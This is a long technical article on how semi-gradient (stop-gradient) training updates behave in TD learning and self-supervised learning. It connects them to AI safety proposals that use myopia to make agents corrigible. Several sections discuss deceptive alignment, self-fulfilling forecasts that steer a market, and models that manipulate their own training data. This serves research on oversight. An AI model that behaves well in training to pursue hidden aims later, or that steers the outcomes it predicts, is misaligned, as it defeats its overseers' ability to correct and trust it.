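# What Semi-Gradient Training Objectives Optimize, and What That Implies for Myopic Agents

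## Stop-gradients, bootstrapped targets and kinds of myopia

A semi-gradient update trains a prediction toward a target that the learner computes from its own parameters, but treats that target as fixed. The code fixes the target with an operation called a stop-gradient. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method for learning to predict future reward from experience, uses semi-gradient updates, as do many deep-learning systems derived from it. Since 2019, some AI safety researchers have hoped that stop-gradients, or something like them inside a trained system, could produce "myopic" agents, which ignore certain consequences of their actions and so have no motive to manipulate them.

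### Rewards, values and the Bellman equation

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in steps. At each step it observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number; then the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for every state, a probability for each available action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define the goal as maximizing the expected return, a discounted sum of rewards:

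G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a delay costs. The value function v(s) gives the expected return from state s under a particular policy. Because the return from now on is just the next reward plus γ times the return after that, values at neighbouring states have to agree with each other. This is the Bellman equation:

v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, r is the reward on the way there, and E averages over what may happen.

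An exercise in the same book makes a good small example. From a home state the agent can go left, which pays 1 at once and 0 on the way back, or right, which pays 0 at once and 2 on the way back. Then it chooses again, forever. Take γ = 0.9 and an agent that always goes right. The Bellman equation gives v(home) = 0 + 0.9 v(right) and v(right) = 2 + 0.9 v(home), and the two solve to about 9.47 and 10.53. An agent that always goes left gets only 5.26 from home. With other discount factors the comparison changes:

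| γ | Value of home, always left | Value of home, always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99.50 |

Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic" because it maximizes only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes farsighted.

### The TD(0) update and the term it drops

A learner that doesn't know how the environment behaves can't solve the Bellman equation directly, but it could wait for the actual outcome and then correct its earlier predictions. Temporal-difference (TD) methods instead correct each prediction toward the next one. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal results for these methods. In Sutton's example, a forecaster estimates every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If Tuesday's estimate is higher than Monday's, a TD method raises the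 estimate for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. The simplest TD method, TD(0), uses the ordinary supervised update rule with the next prediction in place of the actual outcome.

With rewards and discounting added, and θ for the learner's parameters, TD(0) reads:

θ ← θ + α [r + γ v(s′; θ) − v(s; θ)] ∇v(s; θ)

The step size α is a small positive number. The gradient ∇v(s; θ) lists how fast the prediction changes with each parameter. Inside the brackets, r + γ v(s′; θ) is the target, which is called bootstrapped because the learner uses one of its own estimates to update another.

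The rule looks like gradient descent on half the squared bracket, and it almost is. But θ appears twice in the bracket, and calculus requires differentiating both appearances. Honest descent on that loss would move the parameters along

[r + γ v(s′; θ) − v(s; θ)] × [∇v(s; θ) − γ∇v(s′; θ)]

TD(0) keeps ∇v(s; θ) and throws away γ∇v(s′; θ). That is the whole difference, and it is why people call the update a semi-gradient. In code it comes down to one function call:

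```
v      = value(theta, s)
target = r + gamma * value(theta, s_next)
loss   = (stop_gradient(target) - v) ** 2
```

Removing `stop_gradient` from a program changes the update but not the loss. The documentation of JAX, a Python library that computes gradients automatically, says the operation returns its argument unchanged and prevents gradients from flowing through it. For example, the derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, but the computed derivative is 0 if `stop_gradient` is applied to x.

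A reviewer may have to search for the stop-gradient call, because libraries often put it inside other functions. In RLax, a library of reinforcement-learning components, a boolean argument named `stop_target_gradients` controls it. Engineers often also compute the target from a delayed copy of the parameters, called a target network.

A single stop-gradient call can reverse the direction of a parameter's update. In *Advanced Automatic Differentiation in JAX*, Mikulik and Hessel work through one transition with three parameters, a reward of 1 and no discounting. The current state's value is −0.1 and the next state's is 0.1, so the target is 1.1 and the error is 1.2. The gradient of the squared error is (−2.4, −4.8, 2.4) with the stop-gradient and (2.4, −2.4, 2.4) without it. Gradient descent therefore raises the first parameter with the stop-gradient and lowers it without, although the data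 and the reported loss of 1.44 are the same in both cases.

In the same example, a gradient-descent step of size 0.01 with the full gradient raises the earlier estimate by 0.048 and lowers the later one by 0.024, so it closes part of the gap by moving the target down toward the prediction. With the semi-gradient, the step raises the earlier estimate by 0.144. It also raises the target by 0.096, even though the semi-gradient treats the target as fixed, because the two states share features and hence parameters. The stop-gradient omits the learner's effect on its target from the calculation but doesn't remove that effect, which here is four times as large in magnitude as under the full gradient.

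### How a training device became a safety proposal

In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) looked for a form of corrigibility, roughly a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, that an overseer could verify by inspecting a model, since nobody can test a model's behaviour on every input. He supposed that a capable model would search for good actions using an internal model of the world. Indifference to being switched off could then be a stop-gradient in that world model, meaning a part that the search does not optimize through. Hubinger credited this analogy to Scott Garrabrant. On this account, a myopic agent considers only how best to answer the one question in front of it, and this "can be implemented as a stop gradient" against optimizing anything outside that question.

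In TD learning, a programmer writes the block into the training code, whereas in Hubinger's proposal it is part of the trained model's own planning, and training would somehow have to find a model that has it. Hubinger thought such models might be less unusual than they sound. An agent that cares about the world, rather than about its beliefs, will correct its beliefs to fit the world and has no reason to change the world to fit its beliefs, which is already a one-way restriction of this kind. He claimed that myopia would not make a model acceptable by itself, but that it should at least rule out deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims afterwards, because that strategy benefits only an agent with something to gain later.

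A few weeks later Abram Demski tried to work out what these ideas had in common. *Partial Agency* (2019) lists three names for the phenomenon: "myopia" from Hubinger, "stop-gradients" from Garrabrant, and Demski's own "directionality", for the way we change beliefs to fit reality and don't change reality to fit beliefs. The post's most useful comparison is with game theory. In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies. Write f(a, b) for a player's payoff from actually playing a when the opponents expect b and have adapted to it. An equilibrium strategy a* then satisfies

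a* = the a that maximizes f(a, a*)

The strategy affects the payoff through both slots, because opponents who know it will respond to it. The player optimizes through the first slot while holding the second fixed, and ends up at a point where both slots contain the same strategy.

Demski's example is the game of chicken, illustrated here with made-up payoffs. Two drivers head for each other. If they crash, each loses 10. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, nobody gains or loses. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10 percent of the time and loses 0.1 per round on average. But if the opponent can read the first driver's strategy and responds sensibly, the first driver can make the opponent always swerve by going straight 11 percent of the time, for an average gain of 0.11. Going straight every time gains 1. The equilibrium player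 never finds these better strategies because doing so requires considering how one's own strategy affects the other driver.

TD learning has the same structure. The parameters affect both the prediction and the target, but the update optimizes only through the prediction. This structure connects the engineering to the safety proposal more closely than the shared word "gradient" would suggest.

Researchers still build on myopic training. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes letting agents reject updates to themselves without penalty, then training them myopically on the value predicted if they reject, even though they don't actually do so. It cites an approach that replaces distant rewards with an overseer's approval of each step.

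### Three things "myopic" can mean

The term "myopia" was loosely defined from the start. When a reader complained of having no idea what Demski meant by it, Demski replied that he was likely to find any definition too hasty, including his own. Someone reviewing a training objective needs a more precise definition, because the word covers at least three different properties.

Short-horizon myopia, the textbook sense, is training or behaviour that ignores rewards beyond the present step or a short window. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls the extreme case "time-limited" myopia. Demski's follow-up post, *IID vs Myopia*, calls it "absolute" myopia and defines it by a table of weights, in which each decision's own reward has full weight and all other rewards have none.

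Stop-gradient myopia ignores one route of influence, regardless of when its effects occur, because no gradient passes along it. *IID vs Myopia* concedes that the weights can't express this. Suppose a system forecasts tomorrow's share price, and traders act on its forecasts. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, the system can pick the one that the price would match most closely. Absolute myopia allows the system to steer the market in this way because it does so purely for its score on the present question. Only a restriction on the route from forecast to price removes that steering from the calculation.

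The third property concerns the trained agent's own aims. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from "myopic cognition" and holds that the first might produce the second but doesn't guarantee it. In the post's example, pressing a button adds 1 to the reward in this episode and subtracts 10 in the next. Training that counts only the current episode favours pressing, but the reward scheme doesn't determine what the trained agent aims for. An agent could even have the short-sighted aim of never pressing the button, and its behaviour here would look the same as that of an agent that cares about later episodes.

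Hubinger, commenting on Demski's follow-up, defined myopia differently again. He distinguished agents whose aims concern the state of the world, their own experience or only their own output, and he wanted the last kind, whose aims exclude the output's consequences. Such an agent could still have far-reaching effects. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* describes systems that reason at length about distant consequences while aiming only to produce a particular action, such as the one that a process they imitate would have produced.

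Even in the simplest cases, these properties do not always occur together. In the left-or-right example, an agent trained by TD learning with γ = 0.99 and a separate estimate for each state and action learns to pass up the immediate 1 for the delayed 2, even though every update uses a stop-gradient. The stop-gradient blocks the target's derivative but leaves its value unchanged, so the targets still carry the value of the later reward back to earlier estimates. A decision rule that looks only one step ahead is not evidence of myopia either. As Sutton and Barto point out, one-step search on the optimal value function gives actions that are optimal in the long run, since that function already accounts for everything that comes later.

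When γ = 0, the target reduces to r, which doesn't depend on the parameters, so the stop-gradient has no effect. Both versions of the code compute the same update, and the agent is short-sighted and goes left with either one. Neither the value of γ nor the presence of the stop-gradient establishes, in either case, what a more capable agent trained the same way would aim for.

### The argument for safety, and where it needs checking

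The case for building agents this way goes roughly as follows:

1. The training update passes no gradient along a certain route of influence.
2. So training gives the agent no incentive to use that route.
3. So the trained agent will not use it.
4. So its behaviour is predictable and, as far as that route goes, safe.

Hubinger claimed less than this in 2019, but a designer who adds a stop-gradient for safety's sake is relying on something close to it.

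The step from 1 to 2 assumes that one can infer incentives from a training objective. Mikulik and Hessel state that the TD(0) update "is not the gradient of any loss function", and RLax describes the functions differentiated in reinforcement-learning code as "pseudo-loss functions", written so that automatic differentiation reproduces the intended update. If the update does not minimize the loss in the code, a reviewer has to find out whether it descends any other function, what its fixed points are, and whether it converges to them.

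The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* note that a TD target depends on both the learner's current estimates and the agent's behaviour. A programmer can put a stop-gradient on the estimates because they enter the target in code, but this doesn't prevent the agent's behaviour from affecting the target through the world.

Step 3 relies on the assumption that a behaviour won't appear if there is no incentive for it. Demski allowed that a network might come to manipulate its own training data by chance, and Hubinger worried that a model with the right restriction might search for and find a policy that lacks the restriction. To judge whether such things happen, we need to look at the rest of the training setup and at what trained agents have done when given the opportunity.

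Step 4 needs its own check even if the other steps hold. An agent that ignores a causal route can still affect things through it, just as the TD update changed its own target, so whether the agent is safe depends on what those effects are.

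## How to test whether an update descends any loss

TD learning doesn't descend the loss in its code. A short calculation can show that it doesn't descend any other function either. This matters because if it did, everything we know about gradient descent would apply to that function.

Let g(θ) be the direction of the expected update at parameters θ. Suppose g is minus the gradient of some smooth function J. Then ∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ = −∂²J/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. Because the order of differentiation does not matter for smooth functions, ∂gⱼ/∂θᵢ has the same value. The Jacobian of g, the matrix of all these derivatives, is therefore symmetric. If ∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ and ∂gⱼ/∂θᵢ differ for even one pair of indices at one value of θ, no such J exists. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere in parameter space, a suitable J exists.

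When the value function is linear in its parameters, the expected TD(0) update has the form

g(θ) = b − Aθ, with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDR

The matrix Φ has one row of features per state, so Φθ is the list of estimated values. D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the fraction of updates that go to each state. P holds the transition probabilities under the policy, R lists the expected reward from each state, and I is the identity matrix. The Jacobian is −A at every θ, so we only have to check whether A is symmetric. Expanding it gives A = ΦᵀDΦ − γΦᵀDPΦ. The first term is always symmetric, but the second, which comes from the bootstrapped target, usually isn't.

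### A three-state cycle

Take three states that the agent visits in a fixed order, 1→2→3→1, with one parameter per state and equally many updates to each. Then Φ is the identity, D is I/3, and

```
A = 1/3 × [  1   −γ    0 ]
          [  0    1   −γ ]
          [ −γ    0    1 ]
```

Entry (1, 2) is −γ/3 because state 1's estimate moves toward a target that contains state 2's estimate. Entry (2, 1) is 0 because state 2's update doesn't involve state 1. The two entries would be equal if the update were the gradient of a loss function, so no loss function has this update as its gradient. Without the stop-gradient, both entries would be −γ/3.

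We can also see the problem by adding up the update along a closed path. Suppose γ = 0.9, all rewards are zero, and θ₃ stays at 0, while the other two parameters follow a unit square from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back. If the update were the negative gradient of some loss J, the sum of its component along the path would equal the total drop in J, which must be zero for a round trip. The sum is instead −0.3, or +0.3 in the opposite direction, so the update is not the negative gradient of any J.

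The estimates still converge. At γ = 0.9 the eigenvalues of A are about 0.033 and 0.48 ± 0.26i. Their real parts are positive, so the errors shrink. The imaginary parts make the differences between the three estimates rotate as they shrink, which can't happen in plain gradient descent with small steps, because a symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. The spiral would be hard to spot on a plot, since the differences shrink by a factor of more than 100,000 in one turn. With small steps, the loss in the code also falls throughout, so someone watching the curve would have no reason to suspect that the update isn't descending that loss.

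In 1993 Barnard proved that the TD update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. For a linear learner the reason fits on one line. Write φ for the features of the current state and φ′ for those of the next. Each transition contributes

γ(φᵢφ′ⱼ − φⱼφ′ᵢ)

to the difference between entries ij and ji of the Jacobian. This vanishes for every pair of entries only if γ = 0 or the two feature vectors are proportional, although contributions from different transitions can cancel.

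An update can pass the test and still diverge. With a single parameter, the Jacobian is one number, so every smooth update passes, including divergent TD updates, which descend a function with no minimum.

### A function of two sets of parameters

Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023), in *TD Convergence*, describe TD with a function that has two arguments:

H(θ, w) = ½ Σₛ d(s) (E[r + γv(s′; θ)] − v(s; w))²

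Here θ holds the target's parameters, w holds the parameters the learner adjusts, and d(s) is the fraction of updates that go to state s. Each iteration lowers H by changing w with θ fixed, then copies w into θ. TD(0) takes one gradient step before copying, a target network allows several, and fitted value iteration fully minimizes H over w each time. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (Lee and He, 2019) had already described TD as a step on a modified loss of this kind.

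Each TD step reduces a loss whose target is held fixed, but the step also changes the target, so the next step reduces a different loss. The game of chicken has the same two-argument structure. In TD, the arguments are the weights being updated, w, and the weights used to compute the target. If the process converges, the two are equal and the gradient with respect to w is zero, which is the condition for a TD fixed point.

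*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) identifies a quantity other than the loss that shrinks during training, for very wide two-layer networks trained with added noise and regularization. This quantity is the gap between the current value of the regularized objective and the lowest value the network could reach against its current target. The gap shrinks exponentially if the pull toward that minimum is stronger than the target's sensitivity to the learner's own changes. It is awkward to monitor because measuring it means freezing the target and solving a regression problem, but one could do that occasionally on a small model.

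The two-argument form is also the safe way to run the symmetry test on a neural network. Nobody needs to compute the full Jacobian. For two random directions u and z, it's enough to multiply the Jacobian by each and compare:

```
def update(theta):        # H contains no stop_gradient
    return -jax.grad(H, argnums=1)(theta, theta)

_, Ju = jax.jvp(update, (theta,), (u,))
_, Jz = jax.jvp(update, (theta,), (z,))
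gap = jnp.vdot(z, Ju) - jnp.vdot(u, Jz)    # 0 if symmetric
```

The test will pass every semi-gradient update, even one that descends no loss, if a reviewer instead differentiates the gradient of the ordinary loss with `stop_gradient` still inside it. The call also blocks the second differentiation, so the result is the Jacobian for a permanently frozen target, which is always symmetric. For the three-state cycle, this faulty version would return a multiple of the identity matrix. It also helps to use one large, fixed batch, because asymmetries from single transitions may cancel on average. The test should be applied to the raw update, before an optimizer such as Adam rescales it.

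### When TD is a gradient, or nearly one

The asymmetries cancel if the data contain the step from s to s′ exactly as often as the step from s′ to s, because swapping φ and φ′ in the one-line formula flips its sign. Mathematicians call a Markov chain with this property reversible.

Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved a stronger result, which covers neural networks as well as linear functions. If the chain is reversible and the learner samples states as often as the policy visits them in the long run, the expected TD step is exactly gradient descent on half of

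γ ‖v_θ − v‖²_Dir + (1 − γ) ‖v_θ − v‖²_μ

where v_θ is the estimate and v the true value function. The second norm is the average squared error over states. The first, the Dirichlet norm, is half the average squared change in the error from one state to the next, so an error that all states share adds nothing to it. With γ close to 1, this function mostly measures whether the differences between neighbouring states are right, and a common offset costs little.

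If the agent in the three-state example moves in either direction around the cycle with equal probability, every off-diagonal entry of A is −0.15, and the eigenvalues are 0.033, 0.483 and 0.483. These are the real parts of the earlier eigenvalues. The imaginary parts, which caused the rotation, are now zero.

Most tasks aren't reversible, since any step the agent can't undo breaks the condition. Ollivier expects the condition to hold mainly in navigation problems, where the agent picks a neighbouring state and can always go back. Reversibility depends on the environment as well as the policy, so a reviewer generally can't establish it from the policy alone.

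A weaker result holds for irreversible chains. In *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, Liu and Olshevsky (2020) consider a quadratic function f(θ) = (θ − θ*)ᵀM(θ − θ*) with a symmetric matrix M. They call B(θ − θ*) a gradient splitting of f if B + Bᵀ = 2M. Half the gradient of f is one splitting, but B need not be symmetric. All splittings of f have the same inner product with the direction from θ to the solution θ*. Liu and Olshevsky proved that for linear features and on-policy data, the negative of the expected TD(0) update is a splitting of Ollivier's mixed norm, with the distance measured from the TD fixed point instead of the true values.

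In the one-way cycle, suppose that only state 1's estimate is wrong, and that it is too high by 1. The two directions are then:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected TD update | −0.333 | 0 | +0.300 |
| Half-gradient descent on f | −0.333 | +0.150 | +0.150 |

TD and the gradient step correct the faulty estimate at the same speed, but they differ in how they change the other estimates. TD changes only state 3, which bootstraps from state 1, while the gradient step divides the same total change between the two neighbours. On-policy linear TD is therefore a gradient step plus a sideways push, so the estimates can circle the solution and still reach it. With off-policy data, they are no longer guaranteed to reach it.

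### Losses with a worthless minimum

It is at least sensible to minimize the squared TD error, but some systems that learn representations have a loss whose minimum is useless. BYOL and SimSiam learn image features without labels. An encoder network turns two altered versions of an image, such as different crops, into vectors, and a second network, the predictor, predicts one vector from the other. Joint-embedding predictive architectures do something similar with hidden parts of an image or video. In all of these systems, the target comes from the encoder itself or from a slow-moving average of it. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector can achieve zero loss, an outcome called collapse. These systems block the gradient through the target, and they usually don't collapse.

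Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, worked out why in a linear model. Reduce it to a single direction: the encoder multiplies its input by w and the predictor multiplies the result by p. Let the input have variance 1, and let each altered version add independent noise of variance 0.25. The average loss is

½w²(1.25p² − 2p + 1.25)

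The bracket is positive for every p, so true gradient descent always shrinks w, and the encoder's output goes to zero. With the stop-gradient, and equal learning rates for both parameters, the motion is

dw/dt = wp(1 − 1.25p) and dp/dt = w²(1 − 1.25p)

With the stop-gradient, a positive w grows as long as p lies between 0 and 0.8. The encoder affects the loss by scaling both the prediction and the target. A smaller target is easier to match, which is how the full gradient can lead to collapse. The stop-gradient removes the target's term from the update and leaves only the term that moves the prediction toward the target. At p = 0.5, the full gradient shrinks w at a rate of 0.56 per unit of time, while the semi-gradient makes it grow at a rate of 0.19.

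If both parameters start at 0.5, they climb to 0.8, and the loss doubles from 0.070 to 0.144 even though training is going well. The symmetry test fails here too, because the derivative of dw/dt with respect to p is w(1 − 2.5p) and the derivative of dp/dt with respect to w is w(2 − 2.5p), which differ by w.

Training with a stop-gradient can still collapse. Practitioners usually add weight decay, which steadily pulls all parameters toward zero. With a decay rate of 0.1 in the same example, runs with equal starting values above 0.117 settle at 0.683, and runs that start lower collapse. With a rate above 0.2, they all collapse. The predictor also matters. Tian and colleagues report that SimSiam with an ordinary linear predictor reached 68.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark. When they kept the stop-gradient but required the predictor's matrix to be symmetric,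 accuracy was 0.1 percent, no better than guessing.

*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) turns the condition for escape into a ratio that one can estimate before training. It treats the collapsed encoder as a resting point and divides the target's push away from that point by the decay back toward it. A direction grows out of collapse if the ratio exceeds 1. In the example above, the ratio is 1/(1.25p), or 1.6 at p = 0.5. The theory is linear and covers only early training, but its predicted boundary held across more than 800 configurations of a model for tabular data.

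The BYOL paper conjectured that these systems have no hidden objective that they optimize instead of the one in the code. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver et al., 2025) used the symmetry test to prove that, for a squared-error loss and smooth networks with a linear last layer, the stop-gradient update is in general not the gradient of any smooth function.

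As with TD, there are special cases. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn to predict their own next representation. If the predictor is always optimal and the representation follows the semi-gradient, then in the limit of small steps the covariance between the representation's components never changes, so distinct components can't merge. If the transition matrix is also symmetric, and some further assumptions about sampling and initialization hold, training never lowers a measure of how much of the environment's transition structure the representation captures. Without that symmetry the measure can fall, and it did for a while in some of the paper's 100 random environments.

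*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) interprets predictive losses with a stop-gradient more loosely, as approximately maximizing the representation's entropy (roughly, its spread). This is compatible with the theorem, because the update need not be the gradient of an objective that it only approximately maximizes. The interpretation may be good intuition, but a reviewer shouldn't derive a guarantee from it.

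### What a loss curve can hide

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with and without the stop-gradient. The label vectors were also learned, so the network could reach zero loss by mapping everything to one point. Without the stop-gradient, accuracy rose and then declined while the loss kept falling. With it, accuracy stayed high and the loss levelled off at a much higher value. Choosing by final loss would therefore have selected the less accurate network. These were single runs of 200 epochs, and Yao and colleagues warn that collapse can still occasionally happen with the stop-gradient.

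Ponce and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in a more realistic setting, video models trained for 300,000 steps. The loss was lowest early on. Action-recognition accuracy rose at first, then dropped late with a plain stop-gradient and leveled off with a moving-average target. The parameters hadn't settled in either case.

A falling loss curve therefore doesn't show what a semi-gradient update optimizes, and training may be working even when the loss rises. It's better to plot quantities that can be interpreted without reference to the learner's own target. For a value function, that could be the error against returns the agent actually received. For an encoder, it could be the variance of the output across inputs, along with accuracy on a separate task.

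## How to find where the update comes to rest, and how that differs from minimizing the Bellman error

A semi-gradient update usually descends no loss, but it can still come to rest. For a linear learner we can compute the resting point without running any training. The expected TD(0) update is b − Aθ, which is zero at

θ* = A⁻¹b

as long as A has an inverse. This is the TD fixed point. Both A and b are averages over transitions, so a log of past transitions is enough to estimate them:

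```
A = mean(outer(phi, phi - gamma * phi_next))
b = mean(r * phi)
theta_star = solve(A, b)
```

This procedure is called least-squares TD. If step-by-step TD converges, it converges to the same solution. But the solution can also exist when TD diverges, so computing it doesn't show that training will reach it.

No such formula exists for a whole neural network, but part of the check still applies. If the network has a linear output layer and trains without weight decay, its output weights at any resting point must solve the same equation, with the activations of the last hidden layer as `phi`. If the output weights are far from `theta_star`, the network hasn't settled.

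### What is zero at the fixed point

Writing out A and b turns the condition into

ΦᵀD(R + γPΦθ* − Φθ*) = 0

The bracket lists the Bellman error of every state. Each row of the equation multiplies those errors by one feature and averages over states. TD therefore stops when this average is zero for every feature, even though the individual errors can still be large.

This example reuses the one-way cycle 1→2→3→1 with γ = 0.9, but leaving state 3 now gives a reward of 1, and states 1 and 2 share a parameter. The true values are 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69, so no shared estimate can be right for both states 1 and 2.

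| | States 1 and 2 | State 3 | Mean squared value error | Mean squared Bellman error | Mean squared projected Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD fixed point | 3.103 | 3.793 | 0.0237 | 0.0642 | 0 |
| Best approximation | 3.155 | 3.690 | 0.0184 | 0.0498 | 0.0112 |

At the fixed point the Bellman error is −0.31 in state 1 and +0.31 in state 2. The update from one state lowers the shared estimate by as much as the update from the other raises it, so the estimate does not change.

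The last column uses a projection. Let Π be the operation that takes any list of values and returns the closest list the learner can represent, with states weighted by D. The fixed point satisfies

Φθ* = Π(R + γPΦθ*)

At the fixed point, if we compute the targets and then fit them as well as the features allow, we get back the estimates we started from. The projected Bellman error, which is the part of the Bellman error that remains after projection, is therefore zero. Schoknecht's *Optimality of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Linear Function Approximation* explains that TD(0) solves a projected problem exactly, whereas learning from complete returns projects the exact solution. The two generally give different answers, as the table shows.

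### How far the fixed point can be from the best approximation

If the learner samples states as often as the policy visits them, the gap has a limit, and the proof is short. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the TD solution and e₀ the smallest error that the features allow. The TD solution's error has two perpendicular parts. One is v − Πv, the part of the true values that no choice of parameters can capture, and its size is e₀. The other is Πv − Φθ*, which equals γΠP(v − Φθ*) because v satisfies the Bellman equation and Φθ* satisfies the projected one. A projection never lengthens a vector, and under on-policy weights neither does P, so the second part has size at most γe. By Pythagoras,

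e² ≤ e₀² + γ²e², and so e ≤ e₀ / √(1 − γ²)

Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, attributes this bound to work by Bertsekas, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in the 1990s. Sutton and Barto give a looser factor, 1/(1 − γ), which applies to the mean squared error. It's easy to compare the two on different scales by mistake:

| γ | Sharper bound, root-mean-square error | Sharper bound, mean squared error | Looser bound, mean squared error |
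|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 50.3 | 100 |

At γ = 0.99, the factors 7.1 and 100 differ mostly because 7.1 is for the root and 100 is for the square. Taking the square root of 100 puts both on the same scale, where they are 7.1 and 10.

These bounds are worst cases. In the cycle above, the mean squared error at the fixed point is 1.29 times the minimum, well below the bound of 5.26 times. The argument requires on-policy sampling weights. With other weights, P can lengthen vectors, so the argument fails at that step, and no general bound replaces it.

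### Baird's residual gradient

If semi-gradients cause this much trouble, why not differentiate everything? Leemon Baird proposed this in 1995. His residual-gradient method descends the mean squared Bellman error with the update

θ ← θ + α [r + γ v(s′; θ) − v(s; θ)] × [∇v(s; θ) − γ∇v(s″; θ)]

where s′ and s″ are two independent draws of the state that follows s.

The second draw is there because the Bellman error is an average. Write δ for the TD error on one transition. The Bellman error of a state is E[δ], and the gradient of its square is a product of two averages, E[δ] and E[∇δ]. A single sample used in both brackets estimates the average of the product instead. That is the gradient of a different loss, since

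E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

The extra term penalizes a state whose successors have different values, even if the state's value estimate is exactly right. Removing `stop_gradient` from ordinary TD code to "fix" the gradient produces this one-sample version, so it does not minimize the Bellman error in a random environment.

A simulator that can return to an earlier state can supply the second draw. In a deterministic environment, the second draw is unnecessary because it would be the same as the first. An agent acting in the real world usually can't return to the same state to draw another successor.

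With proper samples, the method is true gradient descent, so under the usual step-size conditions it converges to a minimum of the Bellman error however the data were sampled. TD lacks this guarantee. For a neural network, the minimum may be local. A linear learner with independent features has a single minimum if the data cover every state.

Gottwald, Gronauer and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis and Optimisation of Bellman Residual Errors with Neural Function Approximation*, also give an error bound for the minimum of the Bellman error: its root-mean-square error is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the best achievable. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 199, compared with 7.1 for on-policy TD. With off-policy data, minimizing the Bellman error has the better guarantee. Scherrer shows that the Bellman error still bounds the value error, up to a constant that depends on the transitions and the sampling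 weights, while TD has no such bound.

The usual complaint about residual gradients is that they are slow. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant C to a correct value function creates a Bellman error of only (1 − γ)C. The full gradient multiplies that error by another factor of 1 − γ, because raising all the estimates together raises the targets almost as much.

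In the cycle with one parameter per state and γ = 0.9, an offset common to all states shrinks at a rate of 0.033 under TD and 0.0033 under the residual gradient. At γ = 0.99, the residual gradient is 100 times slower than TD. Larger steps don't make up for the slower rate, because at γ = 0.9 the residual gradient becomes unstable at a step size of about 2.2, compared with about 3.2 for TD.

Gottwald and colleagues address the slowness with a Gauss-Newton method, which rescales each step using an estimate of the loss's curvature. The method needs the derivatives of the target, and they argue that including them helps it find better solutions and find them faster. They restrict the method to deterministic problems, where double sampling isn't an issue.

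### The A-split example

A three-state example from Sutton and Barto shows what one-sample residual gradients do. Every episode starts in A and moves to B or C with equal probability, for no reward. From B the episode ends with a reward of 1, and from C it ends with a reward of 0. There is no discounting, so the true values of A, B and C are 1/2, 1 and 0. Each state has its own parameter, so these values can be represented exactly.

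| | A | B | C | Squared TD error, first step | Squared TD error, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD (the true values) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| One-sample residual gradient | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

TD finds the true values. The one-sample residual gradient doesn't, because the true values have twice the average squared TD error, 1/8 against 1/16. We can see where 3/4 comes from by looking at B alone. Its estimate x appears in two errors, one on entering B from A and one on leaving for the reward of 1, so the method minimizes

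(x − 1/2)² + (1 − x)²

and settles halfway between 1/2 and 1. The surprise of landing in B rather than C is real, and no estimate can remove it. The loss merely spreads it over two steps, since two small errors cost less than one large one when squared.

Two independent samples fix this example. The true values of B and C average 1/2, so the Bellman error of A is zero at the true values, as it is for B and C.

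### Why the Bellman error cannot be learned from feature data

The repair stops working after a small change to the environment. In the A-presplit example, the random choice happens before the episode starts. Half the episodes begin in A1, which always leads to B, and half in A2, which always leads to C. A1 and A2 have identical features, so the learner has to give them the same value.

The best estimates are still 1/2, 1 and 0, and TD still finds them. Every transition is now deterministic, so drawing a second successor from A1 gives B again, and the two-sample method becomes identical to the one-sample method. Both converge to 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4, which minimize the Bellman error in this environment. At the correct estimates, A1 has a Bellman error of +1/2 and A2 has one of −1/2, and both errors add to the loss.

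A learner that receives only features and rewards cannot distinguish the two environments. In both, it sees A, then either B followed by a reward of 1 or C followed by a reward of 0, with equal probability. But the Bellman error is smallest at (1/2, 1, 0) in one environment and at (1/2, 3/4, 1/4) in the other, so no algorithm restricted to these data can find the right minimum in both, however many episodes it gets. Sutton and Barto consider this probably the strongest reason not to use the Bellman error as an objective.

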